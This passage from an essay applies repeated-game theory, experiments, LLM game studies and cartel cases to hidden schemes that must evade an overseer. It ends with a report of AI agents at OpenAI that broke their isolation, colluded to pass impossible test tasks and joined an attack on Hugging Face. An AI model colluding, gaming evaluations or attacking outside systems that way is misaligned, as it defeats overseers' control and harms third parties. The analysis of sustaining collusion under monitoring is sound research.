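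Communication, which a later section examines, offers another answer to the instability objection. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, find conditions for a folk theorem in which players who can communicate always have strict incentives. The objection is therefore strongest for players who have independent signals and cannot communicate. Members of a hidden scheme may fit that description fairly well, although agents that watch the same system would probably have correlated signals.

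### Finding and checking an equilibrium

Checking a belief-free equilibrium in the worked game requires only two values, V_R and V_P, that satisfy the equations above. Ely and colleagues reduce the general two-player problem for very patient players to linear programs, which computers solve quickly. The players still need good estimates of δ and ε to choose the right β.

Other strategies are harder to check. If B follows a rule with a fixed number of states, A faces a partially observable Markov decision process. A does not see B's state, so it has to update its beliefs after every signal and find the best action for every belief it might hold. Standard software can do this for small rules and confirm whether a proposed pair is an equilibrium. Finding such a pair is harder because the number of candidates grows very fast with the number of states. With two actions, two signals and no randomizing,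 there are 128 ways to write a rule with two states, about 4 million with four and more than 10^17 with eight. By Sugaya's theorem, suitable strategies exist for patient players, but the players would still have to find them and settle on compatible ones.

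## Retaliation and forgiveness under noise

Players who can't work out an equilibrium may fall back on a simple rule. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which the programs saw one another's moves without error. When errors are possible, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time in the long run, however rare the errors are.

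### How one error echoes

Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat in the worked game, and A misreads B's first move as a defection.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 2, 2 | A then misreads B's move |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 3, −1 | A retaliates for a defection that never happened |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | −1, 3 | B retaliates for round 2 |
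| 4 | defects | cooperates | 3, −1 | A retaliates for round 3 |

The feud continues until another error occurs. If B misreads one of A's defections as cooperation, both players cooperate again. If A instead misreads one of B's cooperative moves as defection, both defect until a further error.

In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. The payoffs of 2, −1, 3 and 0 average 1, half of what the players would get without errors. If each player misreads a move with probability ε, the chance that a player cooperates in round t is

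½ + ½(1−2ε)^(t−1).

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the rate of cooperation between two tit-for-tat players falls to 69 per cent by round 10 and 57 per cent by round 20. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it takes about 350 rounds to fall to 75 per cent, but it still ends up at 50 per cent. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise drastically worsen tit-for-tat's performance.

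Players who discount the future lose less, because they put more weight on the early rounds. With a 5 per cent error rate and a δ of 0.95, two tit-for-tat players average 1.34. A player who always cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner would average 1.86, because it would never prolong a feud. Tit-for-tat is therefore a poor reply to itself under noise.

### The limit on generosity

Molander's remedy is to add some unconditional generosity. A player using generous tit-for-tat cooperates after every good signal and after a fraction γ of bad ones. Forgiving a bad signal ends a cycle of retaliation, but forgiving too often makes defection profitable.

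The limit follows from comparing what a defection gains with what it costs. Suppose A is deciding whether to defect against a generous B.

1. Defecting saves A the cost of cooperating, which is 1.
2. It raises the chance that B sees a bad signal from ε to 1−ε.
3. B answers a bad signal by defecting with probability 1−γ, which costs A 3 in the next round.

B reacts only to the latest signal, so the defection has no further effect on what B does. A has no reason to defect as long as 3δ(1−2ε)(1−γ) ≥ 1, or

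γ ≤ 1 − 1/[3δ(1−2ε)].

With an error rate of 5 per cent and a δ of 0.95, the limit is 61 per cent. The table shows the results at different levels of generosity, with payoffs that include the early rounds.

| Bad signals forgiven | Long-run cooperation between two such players | Their payoff | Payoff of a permanent defector against one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.34 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 76% | 1.63 | 0.56 |
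| 30% | 91% | 1.83 | 1.10 |
| 61% | 97% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 80% | 99% | 1.98 | 2.46 |

Forgiving one bad signal in ten raises long-run cooperation from 50 to 76 per cent, and a permanent defector still does badly. At the highest rate of forgiveness that deters defection, about 97 per cent of moves are cooperative. Noisier signals lower that rate. With 20 per cent errors, the highest rate is 42 per cent and cooperation reaches only 82 per cent. Above about 32 per cent errors, even strict tit-for-tat no longer deters defection.

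If a player forgives less often than the limit, its partner has a reason to cooperate after every signal, and so never to punish. Generous tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only when the forgiveness rate is exactly 61 per cent, because the partner is then indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as in the belief-free equilibria of the previous section.

### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

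Contrite tit-for-tat repairs a different kind of error, in which a player means to cooperate but defects by accident. A player who knows it has made this error accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. If A defects by accident in round 1, B retaliates in round 2 while A cooperates. A doesn't respond to B's defection with its own, so both cooperate in round 3. This doesn't benefit a partner who defects on purpose, because contrite players still retaliate against unprovoked defections.

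Contrition works only if both players agree on who was at fault. If A has privately misread B's move, A regards its own retaliation as justified, while B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates. Neither considers itself at fault, so they take turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players would. If the misleading signal were public, B would know that it appeared to have defected and could accept the punishment. Contrition can therefore restore cooperation after an accidental defection or a misleading public signal, but not after a private misreading.

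A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or −1, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After A's misreading in the table above, A defects in round 2 while B cooperates. Both defect in round 3 and cooperate in round 4. With 5 per cent errors, two such players cooperate in about 86 per cent of rounds in the long run.

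Nowak and Sigmund (1993, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*) simulated evolution among many strategies that could include random choices, and reported that this rule, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. Its weakness is that it keeps trying to cooperate with a permanent defector. In the worked game, the defector collects 3 every other round, which averages 1.54 at a δ of 0.95. This is less than mutual cooperation would bring, but the Pavlov player averages about −0.5.

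In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the three repairs in tournaments and simulations where players sometimes made errors in carrying out their moves. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against strategies that had not adapted to noise. Once the other strategies had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Pavlov was not robust. The ranking may not hold when players misread one another's moves, because contrition is well suited to the errors tested here.

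### People are slow to retaliate

Experiments show that people respond to noise by becoming more patient with apparent defections. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at Harvard. After each round, a game continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move but saw only their partner's resulting move, so they couldn't tell whether a defection was deliberate.

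Cooperating always cost 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. With a benefit of 3, permanent defection is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32 per cent of the time. With the higher benefits, which allow cooperative equilibria, they cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time. At the highest benefit, a small amount of noise did not reduce cooperation, which was 78 per cent without errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in 16, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight.

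In the noisy games that allowed cooperation, people cooperated in 63 to 77 per cent of the rounds right after their partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. A player who was that forgiving after every defection would be open to exploitation, since the limit on forgiveness derived above is 62 per cent at the highest benefit and 24 per cent at a benefit of 4. But with errors, 65 per cent of people used strategies that looked back further than the last round, compared with 28 per cent without errors. The most common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections, which is safer than forgiving at random because a persistent defector is soon punished. A player could still exploit such strategies by alternating between defection and cooperation. In the worked game without errors, a player who does this averages 2.5 against a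 partner who punishes only after two defections in a row.

Few people used tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift, although the latter was an equilibrium at the highest benefit. The 20 candidate strategies did not include contrite tit-for-tat, so the estimates cannot show how many people used it. No strategy accounted for more than 30 per cent of players in any session type, and in each type a substantial number defected throughout, even where this paid badly. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber concluded that many people had not fully learned how others played. FORRT's online atlas of replications records one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in 2016, which succeeded.

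### People with private signals

In the Harvard experiment, both players saw the same moves. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared perfect, public and private monitoring while keeping expected payoffs the same. In the design described in the 2015 working paper, 206 people took part at New York University, each under one kind of monitoring, and games continued with probability 0.9 after each round. Under public and private monitoring, the signal of each player's move was wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other signal. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, but each saw only the signal of the other player's move under private monitoring.

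| Monitoring | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 65% | 46% |
| Public | 73% | 58% |
| Private | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four games of each session, when players had some experience. Overall cooperation under private monitoring did not differ significantly from cooperation under either of the other two conditions. Players with private signals also made matching moves more often than they would have by choosing independently.

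Monitoring mainly changed how people punished. The most common cooperative strategies all punished a single defection under perfect monitoring, but all tolerated a single bad signal under public and private monitoring. After punishing, people with private signals were less willing to return to cooperation than people with public ones. Some leniency was essential, because under public monitoring two players who punished forever after any bad signal would have captured only about 37 per cent of the gain from cooperation.

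These results seem to contradict the theory, in which a player who trusts its partner dismisses a bad private signal as an error, but these players had good reason to doubt their partners. Under private monitoring, 39 per cent of first moves were defections, so a bad signal in the first round meant an 85 per cent chance that the partner had defected. Aoyagi and colleagues note that a population of people with different fixed strategies can take the place of the deliberate randomizing in Sekiguchi's equilibrium. After every game, the players also saw a complete record of both players' moves and signals, which helped them learn how others typically behaved. A close-knit group whose members trusted one another and never saw such records might do worse.

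As in the experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, people reacted more strongly to what they saw when monitoring was more accurate. The simplest belief-free equilibrium predicts the opposite. In that equilibrium, the chance of cooperating falls by 37 percentage points after a bad signal under public or private monitoring, but by only 29 points after a defection under perfect monitoring.

Cooperation is more fragile when partners change. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs that matched people with a new partner from their group in every round, so each person saw only their own partner's move in that round. Groups of 6 and of 14 failed to sustain the cooperation that fixed pairs achieved, even though in theory the threat of punishment spreading through the whole group could have deterred defection.

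### Learning algorithms that set prices

The first evidence about machines came from pricing software. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two programs learn to set prices by Q-learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps a running estimate of each one's value in each situation. The programs could see each other's past prices. Without being told to, they learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices and then slowly raising them again, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) recounts.

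A 2021 follow-up by Calvano and colleagues gave the programs a problem like that of Green and Porter's cartel. The programs chose how much to produce while demand varied at random. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that the follow-up found similar collusion. Simple learning programs can therefore reach collusive outcomes without perfect monitoring, at least in a simulation that gives them time to learn.

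High prices alone do not prove that the programs deter one another by threats. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* also describes simulations by Asker and colleagues of programs that could not condition their prices on the past, and so could not punish anyone. They still produced collusive prices because of the way they updated their estimates. Monitoring would hardly matter to this kind of collusion. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, notes that collusion disappears if the programs experiment often enough, and that it can break down when programs trained in one environment move to a real market. The survey also reports little evidence that many firms use Q-learning to set prices.

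Learning programs may settle on different strategies from those people use. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Kasberger and colleagues found that Q-learning programs with a fixed partner often cooperated by playing win-stay, lose-shift, which people rarely use. The programs seldom cooperated by playing grim trigger.

### Language models that see every move

Researchers have mostly tested language models under perfect monitoring, with a complete and accurate history of everyone's moves. No experiment described here gave each of two language models its own noisy signal of the other's move. The pricing experiment by Keppo and colleagues comes closest, because one agent had to infer its rival's prices from its own sales.

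Tests without noise still give some idea of how models might cope with it. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), most of the 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2. The model nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. Tit-for-tat best described its play, and it punished defections for longer than people did. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a finding by Akata and colleagues that an older model, GPT-4, tended not to forgive even a single defection. Two agents with these habits would be prone to feuds started by errors. The experiment could not test this because its signals were always accurate. Anwar and Georgalos took the payoffs from an earlier experiment with people, in which signals were right only 90 per cent of the time, and left out the noise.

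Other models seem to cooperate out of habit. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents pay into a shared fund over ten rounds, with all contributions visible. If the fund missed its target, a disaster might destroy everything the agents had kept. Four of the five models tested contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk and paying in could only lose them money. When the other five players followed a fixed script, no model consistently chose the most profitable response. Noise would probably not change the behavior of an agent that contributes whatever it sees, but such an agent would not deter others from defecting. Cooperation between copies of a model is therefore weak evidence that the copies monitor and punish one another.

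Models also differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In games with a known last round, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Across generations, cooperation rates fell among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. An agent that did not know which model it faced would have good reason to take a bad signal seriously, as the people in Aoyagi's experiment did.

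Changing partners reduces cooperation among models too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round dilemmas. Repeating the game with visible moves led them to cooperate, but cooperation fell drastically when their co-players varied.

### Language models with noisy or hidden moves

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of noise. The researchers asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write complete strategies for a prisoner's dilemma, then turned the strategies into programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, with or without a 10 per cent chance that each move would be reversed. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 5 and its partner 0.

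With this much noise, two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 each, and two tit-for-tat players 2.25 each. The table shows the average payoff when strategies that the models wrote to be cooperative played one another.

| Model and prompt | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, asked to revise its strategy | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, real-world story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
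| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to revise its strategy | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, real-world story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

GPT-4o's strategies handled errors better than tit-for-tat. Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat unless the prompt presented the game as a real-world situation, such as a trade negotiation. Willis and colleagues suggest that this framing helped Claude write strategies that allow for accidents.

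Noise also tended to help aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players, starting with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral ones, and let players copy those who were more successful. With strategies that Claude had written and then revised, the aggressive ones took over in 16 per cent of runs without noise and 37 per cent with it. The researchers think that noise hides aggression, because players cannot be sure that a defection was deliberate. Noise did not always have this effect, and newer models might write better strategies.

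Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, hid individual moves instead of adding errors. Agents running on Gemini Pro chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered everyone's profit. When two agents could see each other's output, each cut its own from the competitive level of 5 to the jointly best level of 3.75 within five rounds. The researchers then made one agent appear to cheat by raising its output to 5.625. The other returned to the competitive level of 5, as Green and Porter's firms do, and went back to 3.75 once the apparent cheat had cut its output to 2.5.

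In larger groups, the agents still cooperated when they could see each member's output, but when they saw only the total, they acted erratically and did not reach the cooperative outcome. The total was accurate and enough for them to calculate their own profits, but it did not show who had produced too much. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the agents' reliance on fairness, which requires comparing themselves with others. The result also fits the theory of public signals, in which a signal is much less useful for enforcing an agreement if it does not identify who broke it. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

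*Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) describes a stag hunt, a game in which a player does best to cooperate whenever enough others do. Models see public reports of one another's moves, and some of the agents are corrupted. The game tests whether agents can keep trusting one another when reports are unreliable, but no player has a reason to cheat a group that is already cooperating.

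## Communication and mutual checks

Private signals make punishment difficult because no player knows what the others saw. If players can talk, an obvious remedy is to announce their signals after every round. The announcements form a public record, which players can use to decide when to start and stop punishments, as if the signals had been public.

*Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (Matsushima and Kandori, 1998) applies this idea to firms that suspect one another of secret price cuts. Once the firms exchange sales figures, they all have the same evidence. But false reports carry no direct penalty and are often impossible to detect, so the exchange is useful only if players have a reason to tell the truth.

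### Getting honest reports

Suppose A and B play the worked game, and each independently misreads the other's action 5 per cent of the time. They agree that if either reports a bad signal, both will defect for a while. If both cooperate but A receives a bad signal, A knows that it is an error and that reporting it would start a punishment that also hurts A, so A reports a good signal. B can predict this, so B can defect safely. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, identifies this reluctance to report bad signals as an obstacle to enforcing sanctions. If B instead had to pay A after every bad report, A would report a bad signal in every round.

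A's report about B should therefore leave A's own payoff unchanged, which is easy to arrange with three players. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises each of the other two players' payoffs by 1.5, so that all three still get 2 when everyone cooperates. Each player watches one other player and misreads that player's action 5 per cent of the time.

| Who reports | On whom | After a bad report |
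|---|---|---|
| A | B | B pays C 1.11 |
| B | C | C pays A 1.11 |
| C | A | A pays B 1.11 |

Defecting raises a player's chance of having to pay from 5 to 95 per cent, which cancels the gain of 1 from defecting. If everyone cooperates, each player pays as often as it receives, so all three average the full payoff of 2. A's report only moves money between B and C, so A has no reason to lie. If a refusal to pay ends cooperation for good, players with a discount factor δ above about 0.36 prefer to pay.

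*Folk Theorem with Communication* (Obara 2005) explains that the theorems of Compte and of Matsushima and Kandori both use payments of this kind, which depend only on reports by players who neither pay nor receive. Matsushima and Kandori require that, for any two players, the signals of all the others reveal whether either player deviated and, if so, which one. With three or more players, Compte's theorem covers payoffs that are better for everyone than a stage-game equilibrium.

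In a game with only two players, there is no bystander to receive a fine. If B's fine went to A, A would profit from it, so the fine would have to go to an outsider, and false alarms would cost the pair money. With a fine of 1.11 and an error rate of 5 per cent, each player averages 1.94, the same as in the belief-free equilibrium described earlier.

Compte found that players can reduce this loss by reporting late, for the same reason that patient players can gain from late public signals. If A and B announce their signals after every third round, and a player pays a fine only if all three signals about it were bad, the payoff rises to 1.98. But an honest player has a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting three bad signals in a review, and a single defection raises that chance only to about 1 in 420. The fine therefore has to be about 444, which only very patient players would pay.

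These solutions share a weakness with belief-free equilibria. A player whose report never affects its own payoff has no reason to prefer telling the truth to lying. In the three-player example, C could secretly offer A half of any fine that B pays, and A would then gain by reporting bad signals that it never received. McLean and colleagues prove a folk theorem in which a false report always lowers the reporting player's payoff by at least a fixed amount. Matsushima and Kandori had also described a way to reward accurate reports, but for some of the payoffs in their theorem the reward shrinks toward zero as players become more patient.

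### Checking reports against one another

When signals are correlated, players can test each report by comparing it with the others. Suppose each player's signal is good half the time, whatever anyone does. The two signals agree 95 per cent of the time if both players cooperate, but only half the time if either defects, because they are then independent. Two shops would be in a similar position if their sales rose and fell together only while they charged the same price.

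Without talking, these players cannot cooperate, because a defection changes nothing that the other player can see. If both announce their signals at the same moment and treat a mismatch as a bad public signal, that signal has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a detection rate of 50 per cent. The formula for symmetric punishment then gives a payoff of 1.89 if δ is at least 0.54. A player who has cooperated has reason to report honestly, because the truth will match the other report 95 per cent of the time and a lie only 5 per cent. A player who has defected can't hide it, because it no longer knows what the other saw, and whatever it reports will fail to match half the time.

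Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna used this idea in 2016 to show how firms can raise their profits by exchanging sales figures that nobody can verify. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) groups Awaya and Krishna's paper with others in which firms with poor monitoring may need to communicate to collude. Communication in effect makes these firms' monitoring more precise and also helps them agree on when to punish.

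When players delay their reports, correlated signals cause the same problem as in the review strategies discussed earlier, because players can tell how their reviews are going. Compte avoided this by assuming independent signals. Obara instead designs the test so that an honest player's chance of failing is the same whatever it has seen, as in the matching example, where the chance is always 5 per cent. A defection or a false report raises that chance because it makes the player's report less consistent with the others. The method also works for two players.

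Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, lets players talk publicly and needs much weaker conditions. The signals can be noisy and correlated, but for each player there must be another whose signals statistically distinguish between all of that player's actions. Sufficiently patient players can then get close to any feasible payoffs that are better for each of them than a stage-game equilibrium. In the worked game, good-or-bad signals are enough, whereas the theorem for players who cannot talk may require more kinds of signal.

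In Sugaya's construction, the players review one another over long blocks of rounds, and at the end of each block they announce what they will do in the next. If B concludes from its record that A announced the wrong action, B changes its own strategy so that A still does best to carry out the announcement, but B also punishes A for the mistake. The players therefore always know what to expect from each other in the next block. If two players send a pair of messages that should hardly ever occur together, neither can prove which of them lied, so both return to the stage-game equilibrium for a long time.

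The theorem also covers partnerships whose members see only a shared result and so cannot tell who shirked, provided that the result can take enough different values. Sugaya concludes that Radner and colleagues found inefficiency in such partnerships because they considered only strategies based on the public signal. Partners can do better if they also use their private knowledge of their own past actions.

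### Paying to watch

So far, the players have received their signals for free. Often, though, a player has to spend time or money to find out what another did, and nobody can see whether it checked. If A is certain that B will cooperate, A can save the cost by not checking. B can predict this and defect. Even a very small cost is therefore enough to stop the grim trigger strategy from sustaining cooperation.

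A will look only if it is unsure what it will find and would lose something by not knowing. A quiz can create both conditions. Suppose looking costs 0.2, and B picks at random between two equally good ways of cooperating. After the round, A and B each report which one B picked, and both pay a fine to an outsider if their answers differ. Without looking, A would guess wrong half the time, so any fine above 0.4 makes looking worthwhile. By looking, A also sees whether B has defected.

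Players lose much less of their payoff to monitoring if they use spot checks. Suppose that after both have acted, a public lottery selects one round in 100 for a quiz. Looking then reduces a player's payoff by only 0.002 per round on average. A defection has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, so the earlier formula for detection without false alarms gives a minimum δ of about 0.98.

Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) proved a folk theorem for repeated games in which each player decides every round whether to watch the others and whom to watch. Watching lowers a player's payoff but shows the watched player's action accurately. The theorem holds however large this loss is, provided that the players are patient enough, and it doesn't require them to communicate.

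### How cartels check their members

Cartels are the best-documented conspiracies that have to hide from an overseer. According to Levenstein and Suslow's *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, the members of every cartel have to agree on terms, stop one another from cheating and keep newcomers out of the market, and they use communication for all three.

*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the citric acid cartel, which shows how the checks work in practice. The five largest producers of this common food ingredient, with about 60 per cent of world production, colluded from 1991 to 1995. Industrial customers negotiated their prices privately, so a producer could not see its rivals' prices or sales. The cartel solved this problem in several steps.

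1. The members gave each producer a share of the market based on its sales over the previous three years, from 32 per cent for Haarmann & Reimer to 5 per cent for Cerestar.
2. Every month, each producer reported its sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, another member, who collected the figures and passed them on by telephone.
3. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports.
4. A producer that had exceeded its share in one year had to buy citric acid from those that had fallen short in the next.

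At a meeting in November 1991, for example, the members decided that Haarmann & Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from the American company ADM, and it seems to have done so. These purchases worked like fines paid to the other members, and they did not look suspicious because producers in this industry often bought from one another. Each member's production stayed very close to the plan.

The lysine cartel, described earlier, had more trouble with false reports. An employee of Ajinomoto, the cartel's largest member, prepared the monthly "scorecards" that compared sales with quotas. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons, about 5 per cent of its yearly quota, from the cartel's auditors, and the Korean producer Cheil later said it had given the others misleading figures. Harrington and Skrzypacz nevertheless judge the cartel largely successful. In the carbonless paper cartel, a later comparison with actual sales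 confirmed that the members had reported accurately.

### Why a firm would report sales that cost it money

A producer that reports high sales has to compensate the others, so it is tempted to underreport them. If the producers knew total demand, they could detect a false report because the reported sales would not add up to it, and they could then punish everyone. Harrington and Skrzypacz study the harder case in which total demand varies and nobody observes it.

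Suppose five firms agree that each will pay 20 cents, split equally among the other four, for every unit it reports selling. A firm that takes a sale from a rival pays 20 cents and also loses the 5 cents it would have received if the rival had made the sale. In effect, each unit costs it 25 cents more. In the simplest version of the model, where competing firms add a fixed markup to their costs, all five firms raise their prices by 25 cents. None has a reason to undercut the others, so they do not need to observe one another's prices.

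But a firm can save 20 cents by hiding a sale. To prevent this, the cartel makes a price war more likely when total reported sales are lower. Exaggerating sales does not help, because a total higher than the largest possible demand would also risk a war. Firms that have all been honest sometimes still suffer a price war, as in Green and Porter's cartel, because demand really can be low.

How much the firms lose depends on how far demand can rise above its average. If total sales average 100 units and can reach at most 105, price wars cost the firms a fifth of what they gain from the higher price. With a maximum of 110 they lose two-fifths of the gain, and with a maximum of 125 they lose all of it. This is because a firm must be deterred from hiding sales even when demand is at its highest, which makes average demand look like a shortfall. Harrington and Skrzypacz think many cartels operate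 within these limits, because unexpected changes in demand are usually small for the commodities they sell.

*Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) models firms that can see one another's sales but not their prices. In this model, punishing all firms equally cannot support any collusion, but requiring firms that exceed their quotas to compensate the others can. This fits the earlier results on public signals that identify a suspect.

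Outside checks can't rule out hidden sales. A firm can prove with an invoice that it made a sale, but it can't prove that it made no others. Audits can miss hidden sales, as Ajinomoto's did, and Harrington and Skrzypacz report that most cartels did not use auditors. When members of a hidden scheme keep records to police one another, they also create evidence that an overseer can find. The 2011 paper advises antitrust authorities to look for firms that exchange sales reports, firms that compensate rivals through purchases, and periodic price wars.

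### Why members may prefer to see less

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members could learn about one another's sales, even though Stigler's 1964 article on secret price cuts persuaded most economists that a cartel works better when its members can see more. In Italy, members of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, passed a calculator around the table. Each secretly added its own sales, so they learned the total but not one another's figures. Members of a plasterboard cartel reported their sales to an independent consultant, who returned only the total. Both cartels were clearly breaking the law already, so legal compliance does not explain why they hid the individual figures.

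According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, more information makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel adjust its prices, but it also helps a member see where and when to cheat. This last effect can outweigh the other two when the members divide up the market, with each selling only in its home territory. If a firm can always tell when a rival has entered its territory, it does not need the rival's sales figures to detect cheating. It also does not need them to set its own price if its home demand does not depend on demand elsewhere.

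One of their examples, with ten firms and ten markets, shows the size of the effect. Demand in each market is either strong or weak, with an assumed 90 per cent probability of staying the same. The home firm charges 1.95 after strong demand and 1.55 after weak demand. An invader has costs of 1 per unit.

- An invader that cannot tell strong markets from weak ones does best to charge just under 1.55 everywhere, which earns it about 1.07 per market.
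- An invader that has seen the other firms' prices and sales can charge just under 1.95 in the strong markets and just under 1.55 in the weak ones, which earns it about 1.35 per market.

The punishment is the same in both cases, so firms that see more have to be more patient to resist the temptation. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under their conditions, better information never makes this kind of agreement easier to sustain.

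The conditions are restrictive. If firms sometimes miss an invasion of their territory, or need information from other markets to set their own prices, an intermediate amount of information can be best. Less information can also help when demand is constant, because firms may still have to vary their prices over time to reward one another. But the proof for that example covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149.

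The European cartel in copper plumbing tubes, which lasted from 1988 to 2001, fits the theory fairly well. Its members protected one another's home markets. Until at least 1995, tubes had to carry a different certification label in each country, which made foreign sales easier to notice. At first, the members circulated a spreadsheet of each producer's deliveries. From 1998 they sent their figures to a statistical bureau that returned only totals, although they could evidently have kept sharing the details.

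The evidence across cartels is weak. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided the market by territory or customer, compared with ten of the 20 others in the same survey. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this difference is not statistically significant. Another plausible explanation they mention is that firms may report more willingly when their rivals cannot see their individual figures.

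### Rewarding the first member to confess

Secret price cuts may be less of a threat to cartels than Stigler's argument suggests. In a 2006 survey of cartel research, Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cheating ends some cartels, but that new competitors and difficulty in adapting the agreement to changed conditions are greater threats. The research mostly covers cartels that formed and were later discovered, so it provides little evidence about groups whose members distrusted one another too much to form a cartel.

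A member can also betray a cartel by going to the authorities. As Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, notes, some cartels come to light because a participant or an employee comes forward. Leniency programs encourage this by sparing the first member to confess. In the United States, since 1993, the first company to report a cartel before an investigation has begun can escape criminal prosecution if it cooperates. The other members may learn of the report only when investigators arrive, too late to deter it by threatening a price war. Reporting is therefore a final defection, like those in an earlier section that leave the victim unable to retaliate. (A later section considers similar rewards for AI systems that report others.)

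Leniency also makes members afraid of one another. Suppose two firms each expect to gain a total of 7 from staying in a cartel. If one of them reports it, that firm gains 3 and pays no fine, while the other pays a fine of 20. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and escaping the fine, and neither gains anything else. Let r be the chance that the other firm is about to report. Staying silent is better as long as

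7(1−r) − 20r ≥ 3(1−r) − 10r,

which means that r must be below about 29 per cent. If the fine doubles to 40, the limit falls to 17 per cent. Without leniency, a firm that reported would have to pay the fine too, so neither would report even if it expected the other to. Leniency can therefore destroy a cartel that is profitable for both members, if something makes each doubt the other's silence.

The effect of these programs is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. In 2009, the economist Nathan Miller instead studied how the number of cartels discovered in the United States changed over two decades. Discoveries rose around the time of the 1993 reform and then fell below their earlier level, as we would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, although other explanations are possible.

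In a laboratory experiment published in 2012, Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that leniency for people who reported their cartel discouraged cartels from forming but made the remaining ones more stable. Prices fell to the competitive level when people who reported a cartel received a reward as well as immunity. When the rules offered no leniency, some participants still reported their cartel and paid the fine to punish a partner who had undercut them. The threat of reporting can therefore help a cartel deter its members from undercutting each other.

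## What AI agents have been seen to know of one another

The cartels in the previous section consisted of a few firms that knew one another and could sometimes check a report against an invoice or an audit. Groups of AI agents can be much larger, and their members may not know who sent a message. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI cooperated on a large scale without permission, and the incident left a detailed record of what they could and could not check.

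The record comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they worked together to get a passing score by other means. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

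### Unverified names

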